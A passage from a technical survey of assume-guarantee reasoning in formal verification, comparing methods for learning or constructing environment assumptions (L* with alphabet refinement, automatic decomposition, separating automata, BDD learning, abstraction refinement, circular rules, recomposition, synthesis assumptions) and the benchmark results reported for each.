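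Whenever monolithic checking finished, it was faster than this recursive method. It was more than sixty times as fast with two users and still slightly faster with five, although learning with the symmetric rule took only 22.7 seconds with five. With six users, monolithic checking exceeded 1 GB of memory, while learning with refinement needed 47 MB. Learning replaces one large search with many small ones, which saves memory but usually takes longer.

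Some of that time can be avoided by compiling the model once and reusing it. In the earlier study, learning an assumption for one user took 852 membership queries. Each query took about 1.3 seconds, nearly all of which the tool spent recompiling the model. When Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou compiled it only once, the total fell from 818 seconds to 185.

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the recursive method on 16 instances of three systems: the rover arbiter, a model of a self-service gas station, and Chiron, a user interface in which a dispatcher notifies "artists" of events. Only one of the 16 runs finished without refinement, compared with 13 with refinement.

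Refinement doesn't help when the proof needs most of the interface. For one property of Chiron with four artists, refinement reduced the largest assumption only from 39 states to 38. The time rose from 28 seconds to 154 with Backward and to 33 with Forward, because the tool had to learn several inadequate assumptions first. On the gas station with three customers, Backward was the best heuristic. Its largest assumption had 8 states, compared with 18 for AllDiff and 37 for Forward.

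### Different splits of the same system

Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran refinement with two ways of splitting each system. One divides it into two large components, and the other takes one module at a time. The table shows the largest instance for which they report both:

| System | Two components | One module at a time | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 184 s | 47 s | 0.8 s |
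| Chiron, first property, 5 artists | out of memory | 7 s | 1.2 s |
| Chiron, second property, 5 artists | 18 s | over 30 minutes | 1.5 s |
| Rover arbiter, 4 users | 1,194 s | 14 s | 1.5 s |

For the rover arbiter, the largest assumption had 10 states under both splits, so the size of the assumption does not explain the difference. The two-component split puts half the users in one component and the other half in the second with the arbiter, so each check has to explore the combined states of several users. For Chiron's second property, the larger components did better. The two event dispatchers together needed an assumption of only 3 states, whereas the recursive run had reached 76 when it timed out. Presumably the dispatchers interact so closely that separating them creates more work than it saves.

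A compositional method might therefore do badly only because the user chose a bad split. To rule out this explanation, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tried every two-way split of each system they studied. This is possible only for small systems, because n modules allow 2ⁿ − 2 splits if it matters which part is M₁. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks and followed the splits as the systems grew. They used two verifiers, LTSA and FLAVERS, which is based on flow analysis.

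Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than monolithic verification in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke had written in an earlier conference version that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness" of the approach. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the earlier version more favourably, saying that learning did better than monolithic verification for most of its 13 properties and produced assumptions with a single state. Both descriptions could be accurate if the savings on small systems do not grow with system size.

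### Why the two studies differ

The earlier tool had no alphabet refinement, so it learned every assumption over the complete interface. Păsăreanu and colleagues got equally discouraging results without refinement, which suggests that the alphabet accounts for much of the difference.

They also had an advantage in choosing their splits. For the gas station and Chiron, they took the best two-way splits that the exhaustive study had found for the smallest systems and extended them to larger ones. For the recursive method, they generated all possible orders of the modules and picked the one with the fewest interface actions in total. When there were too many orders to generate, they reused the best order from a smaller instance. They did this offline, so the reported times presumably exclude it. A user with a new system would have to run that search or guess a good split.

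The choice of properties had the opposite effect. Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose some of the harder properties from the earlier study, for which learning had produced large assumptions. An average property might have given better results.

The two sets of results are also closer than they first appear. Learning handled a larger instance than monolithic verification only on the rover arbiter, with six users instead of five. The tests stopped at six, so learning might have gone further. On the gas station and Chiron, monolithic verification finished every instance and was always faster. Refinement used less memory than monolithic verification on the largest gas station (5.3 MB against 6.3 MB) and for Chiron's first property (7.8 MB against 13.4 MB). This suggests that it would eventually overtake monolithic verification there, but the experiments do not reach that point. For these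 two systems, the pessimistic conclusion of the exhaustive study still holds.

### Splitting a system automatically

Compiling a program into a model checker's input language often produces one block with no modules. Even when there are modules, they reflect how people organised the code, which may not suit verification. Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, therefore ignore the original modules and divide the variables into groups. Each component controls one group and may read variables from the others.

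Shared variables quickly enlarge the alphabet because each letter is a combination of values for all of them. With n shared Boolean variables, there are 2ⁿ letters. Ideally, the split would minimise the largest number of variables that any component has to handle, counting both its own and those it reads. This problem is NP-complete, so Nam and Alur solve an easier problem for which good tools exist.

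Nam and Alur build a hypergraph, in which an edge can join any number of points. Each variable x is a point, with an edge joining it to all the variables whose initial values or updates depend on x. If the split cuts this edge, some other component has to read x, so x becomes a shared variable. The partitioning program hMETIS then looks for a split into groups of roughly equal size that cuts as few edges as possible. They run it with six different tolerances for unequal sizes and keep the best result.

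For example, suppose that a and b read each other, c and d read each other, and c also reads b. Splitting the variables into {a, b} and {c, d} cuts only the edge of b, so the alphabet has two letters. Splitting them into {a, c} and {b, d} cuts all four edges, so the alphabet has 16.

On 14 models that Nam and Alur had split by hand, the automatic split was never worse by the measure they wanted to minimise, and it was 20% to 40% better on five. They also compared the whole method with NuSMV, a standard symbolic model checker, on 14 models. Learning was faster on ten, sometimes finishing in seconds when NuSMV did not finish in two hours. On two others, the assumptions grew to more than 100 states, and learning took over five minutes while NuSMV took 0.1 seconds. On the last two, only NuSMV finished.

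The ten wins make the splitting look more effective than it was. Four were on artificial models that Nam and Alur knew to have small assumptions. Three more depended on a separate heuristic, which tries deleting transitions from a conjecture before adding states to it. Without this heuristic, the assumptions for those three models became too large.

The user still has to choose the number of components, and the experiments offer no rule for this:

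| Model | 2 components | 3 components | 4 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple4 | 1,526 s | 1.8 s | 0.7 s |
| guidance2 | 1,680 s | 34 s | 6.6 s |
| robot1 | 283 s | unfinished | unfinished |
| syncarb4 | 332 s | 643 s | 4,520 s |

Splitting simple4 into three components instead of two raised the number of shared variables from 5 to 37 but made the check more than 800 times as fast. Every assumption still had only two states, and the components were smaller. For robot1, the number of shared variables also rose, from 5 to 30, but the assumptions became unmanageably large. The number of shared variables is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a split will make the check.

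In *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Zhu, He and colleagues try to improve the guide by also considering how closely variables are related. They use a data-mining algorithm to find variables that often appear in the same update rules, and give the edges between these variables more weight so that the partitioning program avoids cutting them. On a model of Peterson's mutual exclusion algorithm, their split and the unweighted one both had seven shared variables. Verification took 0.65 seconds with their split, 28 seconds with no split and 114 seconds with the unweighted split, so a bad split can be slower than none.

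Their method also slowed the verification of one model, a guidance system. The weights led to 37 shared variables instead of 13, and the time rose from 4 seconds to 20. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because most variables in that model interact directly with no more than two others, so the data-mining algorithm had no useful patterns to find.

Other work, known as recomposition, regroups the existing components. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, learning a model of a black-box system whose components are unknown, with a tool that finds the alphabets and the split together. The tool starts with a guessed alphabet for each component and changes the alphabets when an observation of the whole system contradicts them. In tests on more than 630 systems, it needed up to 100,000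 times fewer membership queries than learning the system as a whole. It learns what the system does, not what a component needs from its environment, so these savings may not carry over to assumptions.

### Signs that a split will pay

A monolithic check is worth trying first. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' experiments, it was faster than every version of learning on 14 of the 15 instances it could finish, all but the rover arbiter with five users. It also requires no decisions about alphabets or splits. Learning becomes attractive when the monolithic check runs out of memory, when M₂ does not exist yet, or when M₂ changes so often that reusing the table for M₁ saves work.

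If the system's size can be varied, for example by adding users, small instances give the best warning that the assumptions will grow too large. For the rover arbiter, each additional user added two states to the largest assumption, and the method kept working. For Chiron's first property with the two-component split, the largest assumption grew from 8 states to 20, then 38, then 110, when memory ran out. If the largest assumption grows this quickly over the first three sizes, that is a good reason to change the split before trying a larger size.

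The components have to stay small as well. On the gas station with the two-component split, the largest assumption had 8 states whether there were three, four or five customers, but the time rose from 2.7 to 184 seconds and the memory from 3 to 248 MB because the components grew. Putting each new customer or user into its own component avoids this, provided that the assumptions between components remain small.

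It is also a good sign if the property mentions only a few interface actions and can be proved with the first alphabet or one close to it. If refinement adds actions until the alphabet covers nearly the whole interface, the two components probably depend on each other too closely. Zhu and colleagues suggest putting all or almost all of the property's variables into M₁, so that M₁ needs less information from M₂.

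A run whose conjectures reach a hundred states is probably not worth continuing, and the time is better spent trying a different number of components or a different grouping of the same modules. In Nam and Alur's experiments, the reported assumptions had two or three states each on the models where learning outperformed NuSMV, and more than a hundred on two of the models where it did worse.

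## Other ways to build a sufficient assumption

When M₂ is already available, a proof does not need the weakest assumption. Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005), in *Symbolic Compositional Verification by Learning Assumptions*, describe exactly which assumptions will do. Let A_w be the weakest assumption over the complete interface alphabet Σ. An assumption A completes the proof exactly when

traces(M₂↾Σ) ⊆ traces(A) ⊆ traces(A_w).

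The left inclusion means M₂ satisfies A, and the right one means M₁ satisfies P under A. If the system violates P, M₂ has a trace outside A_w, so no assumption satisfies both inclusions.

In the channel example, A must permit ⟨send, output, ack⟩, because Output performs it, and must forbid ⟨output⟩, because that trace violates Order. The trace ⟨send, send⟩ is optional because Output never performs it and Input never takes part in the second send, so the proof works whether or not A permits it. L* gets the answer "yes" for every optional trace, because its target is A_w. This can force it to learn distinctions the proof does not need, which is why L* could not find the one-state assumption "never perform c" for the countdown component. Other methods leave the optional traces undecided or target M₂ instead of A_w.

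### The smallest separating automaton

An assumption that completes the proof separates two sets of traces: those that M₂ can perform and those that can lead M₁ to a violation. Gupta, McMillan and Fu (2007) look for the smallest automaton that does this, as Abd Elkader (2016) recounts in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. They use a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or establishes that none exist. The search works as follows:

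1. Keep a list of traces that A must permit and a list of traces that A must forbid. Both start empty.
2. Ask the solver for an automaton with k states that agrees with both lists. If there is none, increase k by one and ask again.
3. Check whether A keeps M₁ safe and whether M₂ satisfies A. If both hold, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the trace from the failed check. If M₂ can perform it and it can also lead M₁ to a violation, report a real violation. If not, add it to the appropriate list and go back to step 2.

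The bound k increases only when no automaton of the current size fits the traces collected so far, so the first automaton to pass both checks is as small as possible. For the countdown component with an environment that never performs c, one state is enough.

Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2009) also learn a minimal separating automaton, but they do it by minimising a finite-state machine whose unspecified outputs correspond to the optional traces. Both versions of the problem are NP-hard, whereas the number of queries L* makes is polynomial in the size of its target. The extra search is worthwhile if a very small assumption exists and the weakest one is large.

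### Learning with decision diagrams

L* has a different problem when components communicate through shared Boolean variables, as in hardware, because the alphabet doubles in size with each variable. The observation table needs a row for every combination of state and letter, so filling it one query at a time is infeasible.

Alur, Madhusudan and Nam keep L* but store its data in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that often represent very large sets of Boolean values compactly. Given a state and a pattern of yes and no answers, their tool computes the set of all letters that produce this pattern. These letters all lead to the same next state, so a single transition can be labelled with a formula such as "x is true and y is false" instead of thousands of separate letters.

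Alur and colleagues built the method into the model checker NuSMV and tested it on models with around 100 variables. In some cases it cut time or memory by a factor of ten to a hundred, or finished when NuSMV alone could not. In others it did not help, which they attribute to splits for which no good assumption exists. BDDs make a large alphabet manageable, but they do not reduce the number of states that L* has to learn.

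He, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Symbolic Assume-Guarantee Reasoning through BDD Learning*, object that this method is only partly symbolic because it still lists the assumption's states one by one. They represent the assumption with two Boolean formulas over M₂'s variables, one for the possible initial states and one for the possible steps. They learn each formula with a separate copy of a BDD-learning algorithm. For a formula whose BDD has n nodes, the algorithm proposes at most n candidates, and the number of membership queries is roughly quadratic in n.

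The teacher answers membership queries using M₂'s formulas, so the target is M₂ rather than the weakest assumption. If the algorithm finds no simpler assumption first, it eventually learns M₂.

A failed check also gives this method more information. A BDD-based model checker computes a sequence of sets of states, which can represent very many failing traces. He and colleagues keep the whole sequence. After each revision of the assumption, they test whether any of the false alarms in the sequence remain and run the model checker again only when none do.

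Their tool outperformed NuSMV on four benchmark problems (two versions of Rubik's cube, the dining philosophers and the dining cryptographers) and used less time and memory on an industrial gate control system. They argue that the negative findings of Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke's exhaustive study of splits no longer apply. But that study used tools that explore states one at a time, and five successes with a different kind of model checker do not show whether a typical system benefits.

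### Refining an abstraction of the environment

Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, build the assumption directly from M₂. Their method, AGAR, groups M₂'s states into abstract states. An abstract state can perform an action if at least one of the states in it can, possibly after steps outside the interface. The abstraction therefore permits everything that M₂ can do, and the discharge check holds by construction. Only the safety check remains:

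1. Start with one abstract state that contains all of M₂'s states and permits every interface action.
2. Check whether M₁ satisfies P under this assumption. If it does, stop.
3. Otherwise, follow the failing path in M₂. If M₂ can complete it, report a real violation.
4. If M₂ gets stuck, split the abstract state at that point. Put the states that can take the next step of the path in one part and the rest in the other. Go back to step 2.

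For the channel, the first check fails on ⟨output⟩. Output cannot perform this action from its initial state, so AGAR separates state 1, where output is possible, from states 0 and 2. The new assumption permits send and ack in its first state and only output in its second, and it passes the check. Bobaru and colleagues count two fewer states and two fewer iterations than with L*. However, in the earlier section L* also stopped at its second conjecture on this channel, with two states, so this example does not clearly favour either method.

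A more important difference is that AGAR's assumptions can be non-deterministic, because two states in the same group may move to different groups on the same action. A deterministic automaton for the same traces can be exponentially larger. Non-determinism does not complicate the safety check, which composes the assumption with M₁. It would complicate the discharge check, since testing M₂ against a non-deterministic assumption usually means determinising the assumption first, but AGAR does not need that check.

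In the worst case, AGAR keeps splitting until it has reconstructed M₂, so the number of refinements is at most the number of states in M₂. The corresponding limit for L* is the size of the weakest assumption, which depends on M₁ and P. One would therefore expect AGAR to do well when M₂ is small. The experiments roughly agree. In this table, both methods also refine the interface alphabet:

| System | M₁ with property | M₂ | AGAR: largest assumption, time | L*: largest assumption, time |
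|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 134,456 states | 3,447 states | 5 states, 83 s | 8 states, 189 s |
| K9 rover executive | 544 states | 41 states | 3 states, 2.1 s | 4 states, 3.3 s |
| Chiron, second property, 4 artists | 846 states | 5,559 states | 16 states, 108 s | 3 states, 2.0 s |
| Rover arbiter, 3 users | 6,683 states | 7,138 states | 9 states, 180 s | 8 states, 13 s |

The arbiter with four users is one exception to this pattern. Its M₂ is less than a tenth of the size of M₁, but AGAR hit the 30-minute limit, while L* finished in about 20 minutes.

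Across all 15 instances with these splits, each method was faster on seven, and neither finished the remaining one. Bobaru and colleagues then chose new splits that made the two components as close in size as possible. Without alphabet refinement, AGAR was faster on all nine instances that at least one method finished. With refinement, each method was faster on six of the 12 instances. Most of AGAR's advantage therefore disappears once L* has a suitable alphabet.

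### Two assumptions that depend on each other

An assumption for the two-premise rule must permit everything that M₂ can do, including behaviour that M₁ would never let happen. Abd Elkader avoids this with a circular rule, which uses an assumption g₁ about M₁ and an assumption g₂ about M₂:

1. M₁ stays within g₁ for k steps whenever the first k − 1 steps are within g₂.
2. M₂ stays within g₂ for k steps whenever the first k − 1 steps are within g₁.
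3. g₁‖g₂ satisfies P.

Conclusion: M₁‖M₂ satisfies P.

The rule is sound. Suppose some trace of the whole system leaves g₁ or g₂, and take a shortest such trace. If it leaves g₁, all its earlier steps are within g₂, so premise 1 guarantees that its last step is within g₁, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for g₂. Every trace of the system is therefore within both assumptions, so by premise 3 the system satisfies the property. The rule is also complete, because M₁ and M₂, with their internal actions hidden, can serve as g₁ and g₂ whenever the system is correct.

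Abd Elkader illustrates the rule with a modified channel in which send and ack must alternate. Neither side guarantees the alternation alone, because the input side could perform an extra ack and the output side could perform an extra send. Each extra step needs the other side to take part, which it never does at that point, so neither assumption has to describe what would happen next. Two states are enough for each assumption, whereas L* needs a three-state assumption for the two-premise rule.

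L* is poorly suited to finding such a pair because the right answer for one assumption depends on the other. Suppose premise 1 fails because M₁ can perform a trace σ followed by an action a, where g₂ permits σ but g₁ forbids σa. Either g₂ should forbid σ or g₁ should permit σa, and nothing determines which. Abd Elkader's algorithm records this choice as the constraint "σ is not in g₂ or σa is in g₁" and gives all such constraints to a SAT solver. The solver looks for the pair with the fewest total states, raising the limit on states only when no pair of the current size satisfies the constraints.

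The largest instance of each system gave these results, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| System | Circular rule: states in g₁ and g₂ | Time | L*: states in A | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 3 and 3 | 309 s | over 207 | unfinished |
| Chiron, 5 artists | 2 and 2 | 34 s | 122 | 33 s |
| Client–server, 9 clients | 10 and 2 | 250 s | 2,816 | 725 s |
| Rover arbiter, 4 users | 9 and 2 | 1,221 s | over 1,210 | unfinished |

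The reduction in size is large, but L* seems to have run without alphabet refinement, because its assumptions for Chiron have exactly the sizes that Bobaru and colleagues report for L* without it. With refinement, their L* tool had solved the same gas station problem in 189 seconds on an older computer, with an 8-state assumption. A small alphabet may therefore achieve much of what the circular rule does. Abd Elkader left combining the two to future work.

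Small assumptions can also take a long time to find. When the rover arbiter went from two users to four, the combined size of the two assumptions grew only from 7 states to 11, but the time to find them rose from 4 seconds to more than 20 minutes.

### Recomposition

The methods so far take the split into M₁ and M₂ as given. In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) first break a system into the smallest pieces they can, then regroup the pieces into components that are efficient to check. They work with specifications in TLA+, a language that describes a system through its variables and the actions that change them. Variables that occur in the same expression must stay together, but otherwise each variable can be its own component.

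Their tool starts with the component that contains the property's variables and adds an error state π for violations. If π is reachable, the tool minimises the next component and composes it with the result so far. It stops with a proof as soon as π becomes unreachable. Stopping early is sound because leaving out a component can only add behaviour. The components added up to that point serve as the assumption. They permit everything the full environment can do and are enough to keep the first component safe.

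The order therefore matters. The tool starts with the components that can affect the property most directly and drops those that cannot affect it. For one lock-server protocol, the first component was safe by itself. The tool finished in about a second after 61 states, while TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, had not finished after ten minutes.

Regrouping helps when the smallest pieces are not the best ones to check. In the two-phase commit protocol, a transaction manager tells databases to commit a transaction only after all of them report that they are prepared. The property to check is that no database commits a transaction that another has aborted. The specification splits into four components: the databases, the network messages and two parts of the transaction manager. Merging the network with one part of the manager cut the time for ten databases from 92 seconds to 51. With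 nine databases, TLC explored 10.3 million states in almost ten minutes, whereas a hand-chosen grouping required exploring only 145,176 states and took 19 seconds.

On 33 benchmarks, the tool with hand-chosen groupings verified 29 and TLC verified 24. Each was faster on 14, and they tied on five. To choose groupings automatically, Dardik and colleagues run four strategies in parallel and take the first answer. This version verified 32 benchmarks. One of the four strategies is to run TLC on the whole system, and it finished first in 18 of the 32 cases. The compositional strategies verified eight of the nine benchmarks that TLC alone could not finish.

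The number of components was a good predictor of success. With hand-chosen groupings, recomposition was faster than single-threaded TLC on every benchmark that split into at least four components.

### Invariants for any number of servers

Checking two-phase commit with ten databases does not show that it works with eleven. A proof for any number of databases usually relies on an inductive invariant, a condition that holds initially, remains true after every step and implies the property being verified. It is like a loop invariant, but for a whole system. Finding one is hard because every action of every component must preserve the same formula.

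Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, replace it with a local invariant for each component. A local invariant has to survive only that component's steps, and the proof may use an assumption about the others. For two-phase commit, the databases agree under this assumption about the messages they receive:

- If any database receives a commit message, every database has already sent a message saying that it is prepared.
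- If any database receives an abort message, none has received a commit message.

The network guarantees this if the transaction manager sends messages according to similar rules, which the manager does without further assumptions. The conjunction of the three local invariants, with some extra variables that record which messages have occurred, is an inductive invariant for the whole protocol.

Dardik and Kang used an existing tool, Endive, to find the invariants. Finding a single invariant for two-phase commit took 35 seconds, while finding the three local ones took 15, 30 and 6 seconds. The compositional method was therefore slightly faster because the three searches ran in parallel, but it would have been slower if they had run one after another.

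The gain was clearer for a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a log consistent across servers. Endive could not find an invariant for the whole protocol, and Dardik and Kang's manual proof had 1,686 steps. After they split the protocol into three components, Endive found the invariant for the smallest. They wrote the other two invariants by hand, and the three proofs together had 372 steps.

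In both studies, people chose the split and wrote the assumptions. The results show that a good assumption can make a proof much shorter, but not that an algorithm can find one for such protocols. Dardik and Kang leave automatic inference to future work, including whether their logic could express a component's weakest assumption.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the user wants a proof about one known M₂ or a requirement that any future environment can be tested against.

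| Method | What it aims for | Use when M₂ is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Direct construction | the weakest assumption | yes |
| L*, with or without BDDs | the weakest assumption, but it usually stops earlier | yes, if a permissiveness check replaces the discharge check |
| Separating automata | the smallest assumption that completes the proof | no |
| Abstraction refinement of M₂, or learning M₂'s formulas | a simplified version of M₂ | no |
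| Circular reasoning | the smallest pair of assumptions | no |
| Recomposition | a verdict on the whole system | no |
| Local invariants | a proof of a handwritten assume-guarantee claim | yes, but someone has to supply the assumption |

For a known M₂ that is too large to check monolithically, L* with alphabet refinement is a reasonable first choice. If the components share many Boolean variables, the BDD versions are more suitable. Abstraction refinement is worth trying when M₂ is much smaller than M₁. If L* keeps producing large assumptions, a separating automaton or the circular rule is worth trying. Recomposition suits specifications that break into four or more pieces. If the proof must cover any number of processes, local invariants are the only option in the table.

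The old assumption can be reused for a new version of M₂, because whether it keeps M₁ safe does not depend on M₂. The new version only has to pass the discharge check. With the circular rule, only premise 2 needs checking again. As with an L* run that stopped early, a version that fails the check may still be safe, so such an assumption should not go into a specification as a statement of what M₁ needs.

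## Assumptions for liveness, probabilistic and infinite-state systems

The automata methods described so far need finite models and safety properties. The weakest assumption can be defined without either restriction, provided the property holds or fails on each run of the system separately. For a fixed component, an environment trace is acceptable if every run of the component that fits the trace satisfies the property. Whether a trace is acceptable does not depend on what else the environment can do, so the union of two sufficient assumptions is also sufficient. The set of all acceptable traces is therefore the unique weakest assumption.

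However, there may be no finite automaton for this set and no algorithm that computes it. An environment may also satisfy the assumption by blocking, which is a particular problem for liveness properties. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as an output after every input. A finite trace cannot show a violation, because the output might still come. For example, an environment that refuses every send stops the channel after one item, so there are no infinite runs. If the definition considers only infinite runs, the property holds vacuously. One remedy is to count a run that cannot continue as complete, so that the missing output is a violation. Another is to require that the environment never refuse an action the component initiates.

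There may not be a unique weakest assumption when the component does not exist yet, or when a requirement on probabilities must be expressed as separate bounds.

### When the component does not exist yet

Synthesis constructs a component automatically from a specification. A specification is realisable if some component satisfies it whatever the environment does. An assumption about the environment may make an unrealisable specification realisable. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) derives such assumptions from the specification alone.

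There may be no unique weakest environment assumption. In one example, the component controls a signal *out*, and the environment controls *in₁* and *in₂*. The specification requires that *out* stay on until *in₁* arrives, or that *out* stay off until *in₂* arrives. Keeping *out* on succeeds if *in₁* is certain to arrive, and keeping it off succeeds if *in₂* is. But if it is only certain that one of the two will arrive, the component has to choose a setting before it can be determined which one is right. A unique weakest assumption would have to cover both cases, and no single component can handle both.

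For a given component, the weakest assumption is again unique. For example, a component that always keeps the output *out* on needs *in₁* to arrive eventually or *in₂* to arrive in the first step.

An assumption for synthesis must also be one that the environment can satisfy whatever the component does. Suppose that *out* must stay on until a signal, *in*, arrives. The assumption "*out* is on at some point" makes this specification realisable, but only because the component can make the assumption false by keeping *out* off forever, and then it no longer has to meet the specification.

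Logical weakness can mislead in a similar way. In another of their examples, the component must turn on `out` one step after each `in`, but must never keep it on for two steps in a row. Two consecutive `in`s make this impossible, so the natural assumption is that they never occur. A weaker assumption also allows any run in which the component ever turns on `out` without an `in` one step earlier. This assumption is still sufficient, but only for a component that never does this, so the addition restricts the component instead of the environment.

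### From a game to an assumption

Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption from a game in which the component and the environment take turns to move:

1. Find all states from which the two players could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated.
2. Forbid every environment move that leaves this set. This is the safety part of the assumption.
3. Require fairness for the remaining environment moves. If play reaches the start of a move infinitely often, the environment has to make that move infinitely often.
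4. Drop these fairness requirements one at a time, as long as the component can still win without them.

Steps 1 and 2 take polynomial time. Finding the smallest set of fairness requirements is NP-hard, so step 4 instead finds a set from which no single requirement can be dropped. Step 4 takes polynomial time for Büchi specifications, which require play to visit certain states infinitely often. For parity specifications, a more general class that covers every property of infinite runs that finite automata can express, each test in step 4 is in NP ∩ coNP, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

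The test in step 4 replaces fair moves with random ones. If a move has a fixed positive probability and is available infinitely often, it will occur infinitely often with probability 1. Winning the random game with probability 1 therefore corresponds to winning the original game under the fairness requirements.

The method grew out of work on hardware specifications, one of which reduces to this problem. The component must grant every request in the next step or later, but it must not grant in the step after a cancel or a grant. An environment that sends cancel forever makes this impossible. Assuming that it never sends cancel is sufficient, but excludes far too much. Assuming that cancel is off at some point at or after each request excludes less, but is too weak for a component that has to choose its output before it reads the input. The environment can repeat the request just as the component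 grants the first one, and then send cancel forever. The assumption holds because cancel was off at both requests, but the second request is never granted. Requiring cancel to be off at some point strictly after each request is sufficient. Chatterjee and colleagues found infinitely many other sufficient assumptions between these last two.

For this specification, their algorithm returned an automaton that they could not express as a formula in linear temporal logic, the standard language for such properties. A synthesis tool could still build a working component from it, although the automaton was not the weakest possible assumption.

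Chatterjee and colleagues also claimed that the safety part is the unique minimal one that forbids only moves that immediately violate the specification. Brenguier (2016) gives a counterexample in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*. The component outputs o₁ or o₂, and the environment must give the matching answer, i₁ or i₂. Assuming a correct answer to o₁ is enough, because the component can choose o₁. Assuming a correct answer to o₂ is also enough, and neither assumption is weaker than the other. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) likewise describes minimal safety assumptions as not unique.

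This objection does not invalidate the algorithm itself. Step 2 requires correct answers to both outputs, which is the unique smallest safety assumption that works from every state where cooperation could succeed. A component that always chooses o₁ would need a weaker assumption.

### Permissive assumptions

If several teams build their components at the same time, an assumption that is too specific can rule out designs that would have worked together. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, therefore look for assumptions that are sufficient, that the environment can satisfy whatever the component does, and that allow every run that satisfies the specification, which they call permissiveness.

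In one example, the component needs play to end up within two states, v₁ and v₂, while the environment's own goal is to end up in v₁ alone. An earlier algorithm produces an assumption that requires the environment to make a certain other move infinitely often if play visits v₁ infinitely often. This is sufficient for the component, but it rules out staying in v₁, so the environment cannot satisfy the assumption and reach its own goal. The permissive assumption only requires the environment to eventually stop making one harmful move, which is compatible with both goals.

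Anand and colleagues prove that three kinds of requirement are always enough to build a permissive assumption:

- The environment never makes a certain move.
- It makes a certain move only finitely often.
- If play reaches the starting states of a group of moves infinitely often, the environment makes at least one move from the group infinitely often.

The algorithm takes O(n⁴) time for a parity game with n states. It avoids the NP-hardness of the earlier problem because it does not minimise the assumption.

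A permissive assumption keeps every successful run, but it is not necessarily the weakest assumption because it may forbid failing runs that a particular component would never enter. In Brenguier's example, the permissive assumption requires correct answers to both outputs, even if the eventual component uses only o₁.

### Can an assumption be too weak?

The usual argument for weak assumptions is robustness. A synthesised component guarantees nothing on traces that violate its assumption, so a weaker assumption extends the guarantee to more environments. Brenguier gives the example of a sender on an unreliable network. If the designer assumes that the network never loses two packets in a row, the resulting sender may do anything after two consecutive losses. The weaker assumption that repeated sending eventually brings an acknowledgement covers any finite number of losses. Brenguier's algorithm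 starts from a sufficient assumption and weakens it as far as possible, while ensuring that the environment can still satisfy it by itself. The algorithm takes exponential time for parity specifications.

In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) argue for the opposite preference when a deployed system observes a violation of its assumption. They work with GR(1) specifications, which give both the environment and the component initial conditions, constraints on each step and conditions that must hold infinitely often. This restricted form allows synthesis in polynomial time.

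The main example is an arbiter that controls access to a bus. It must eventually grant every request, never grant two at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. The original assumption is that the arbiter is always active. When the arbiter becomes inactive during operation, an earlier repair method drops both this assumption and the rule against granting while inactive. Weakening the assumption to "the arbiter is active infinitely often" would have preserved all the guarantees.

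This shows that an assumption can be weakened too far for the guarantees to survive. Georgescu and colleagues go further and argue that, among revisions that preserve the same guarantees, the one with the strongest assumption is preferable. Brenguier's example illustrates why. Suppose that an engineer has to choose between three revised assumptions:

- **A₁:** the environment answers both o₁ and o₂ correctly.
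- **A₂:** it answers o₁ correctly.
- **A₃:** it answers o₂ correctly.

All three are sufficient, and A₁ is the strongest. If the engineer chooses A₃, the component will use o₂. If the environment then gives a wrong answer to o₂, the next revision has to allow that answer. Since revisions may only weaken the assumption, it also has to keep allowing the wrong answers to o₁ that A₃ allowed. Neither output is then safe, so the specification has to change. If the engineer had chosen A₁, the next revision could have been A₂, and the component could have switched to o₁.

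A₃ allowed wrong answers to o₁ only because the component did not need correct ones; nobody had observed a wrong answer. A weak assumption is a good statement of what a component needs but a poor estimate of what its environment does, so treating it as evidence about the environment is misleading.

The argument also depends on the rule that revisions can only weaken the assumption. An engineer who could withdraw the unsupported permission would lose nothing by starting with A₃. Georgescu and colleagues consider this, but object that tightening an assumption either fits it too closely to the current guarantees or needs more data than a deployed system usually provides. However, the guarantees lapse more often under the stronger assumption they prefer. Their argument is also not an objection to the weakest assumption for a fixed component, where there are no incomparable alternatives to choose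 between.

### Dividing a failure probability

Some requirements concern the probability of failure rather than any single run. Suppose a mission fails if a sensor freezes or sends a corrupted reading, these two events cannot both occur, and the mission may fail with probability at most 0.1. The assumption is a pair of bounds (p₁, p₂), one on the probability of each event.

Because the events are disjoint, their probabilities add up. An environment may reach both bounds, so a pair is sufficient exactly when p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.1. The pair (0.1, 0) is maximal, because raising either bound would allow a total above 0.1. The same is true of every other pair that sums to 0.1, such as (0, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05). A single weakest pair would need both bounds to be at least 0.1, but this would allow the mission to fail with probability 0.2.

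As with the sensor and the motor controller earlier, the joint condition is unique, but it can be divided into separate bounds in more than one way. No set of allowed traces can express this condition, because whether a failing trace is acceptable depends on its probability. The environment may perform the trace with probability 0.1 but not with probability 0.2.

### Learning probabilistic assumptions

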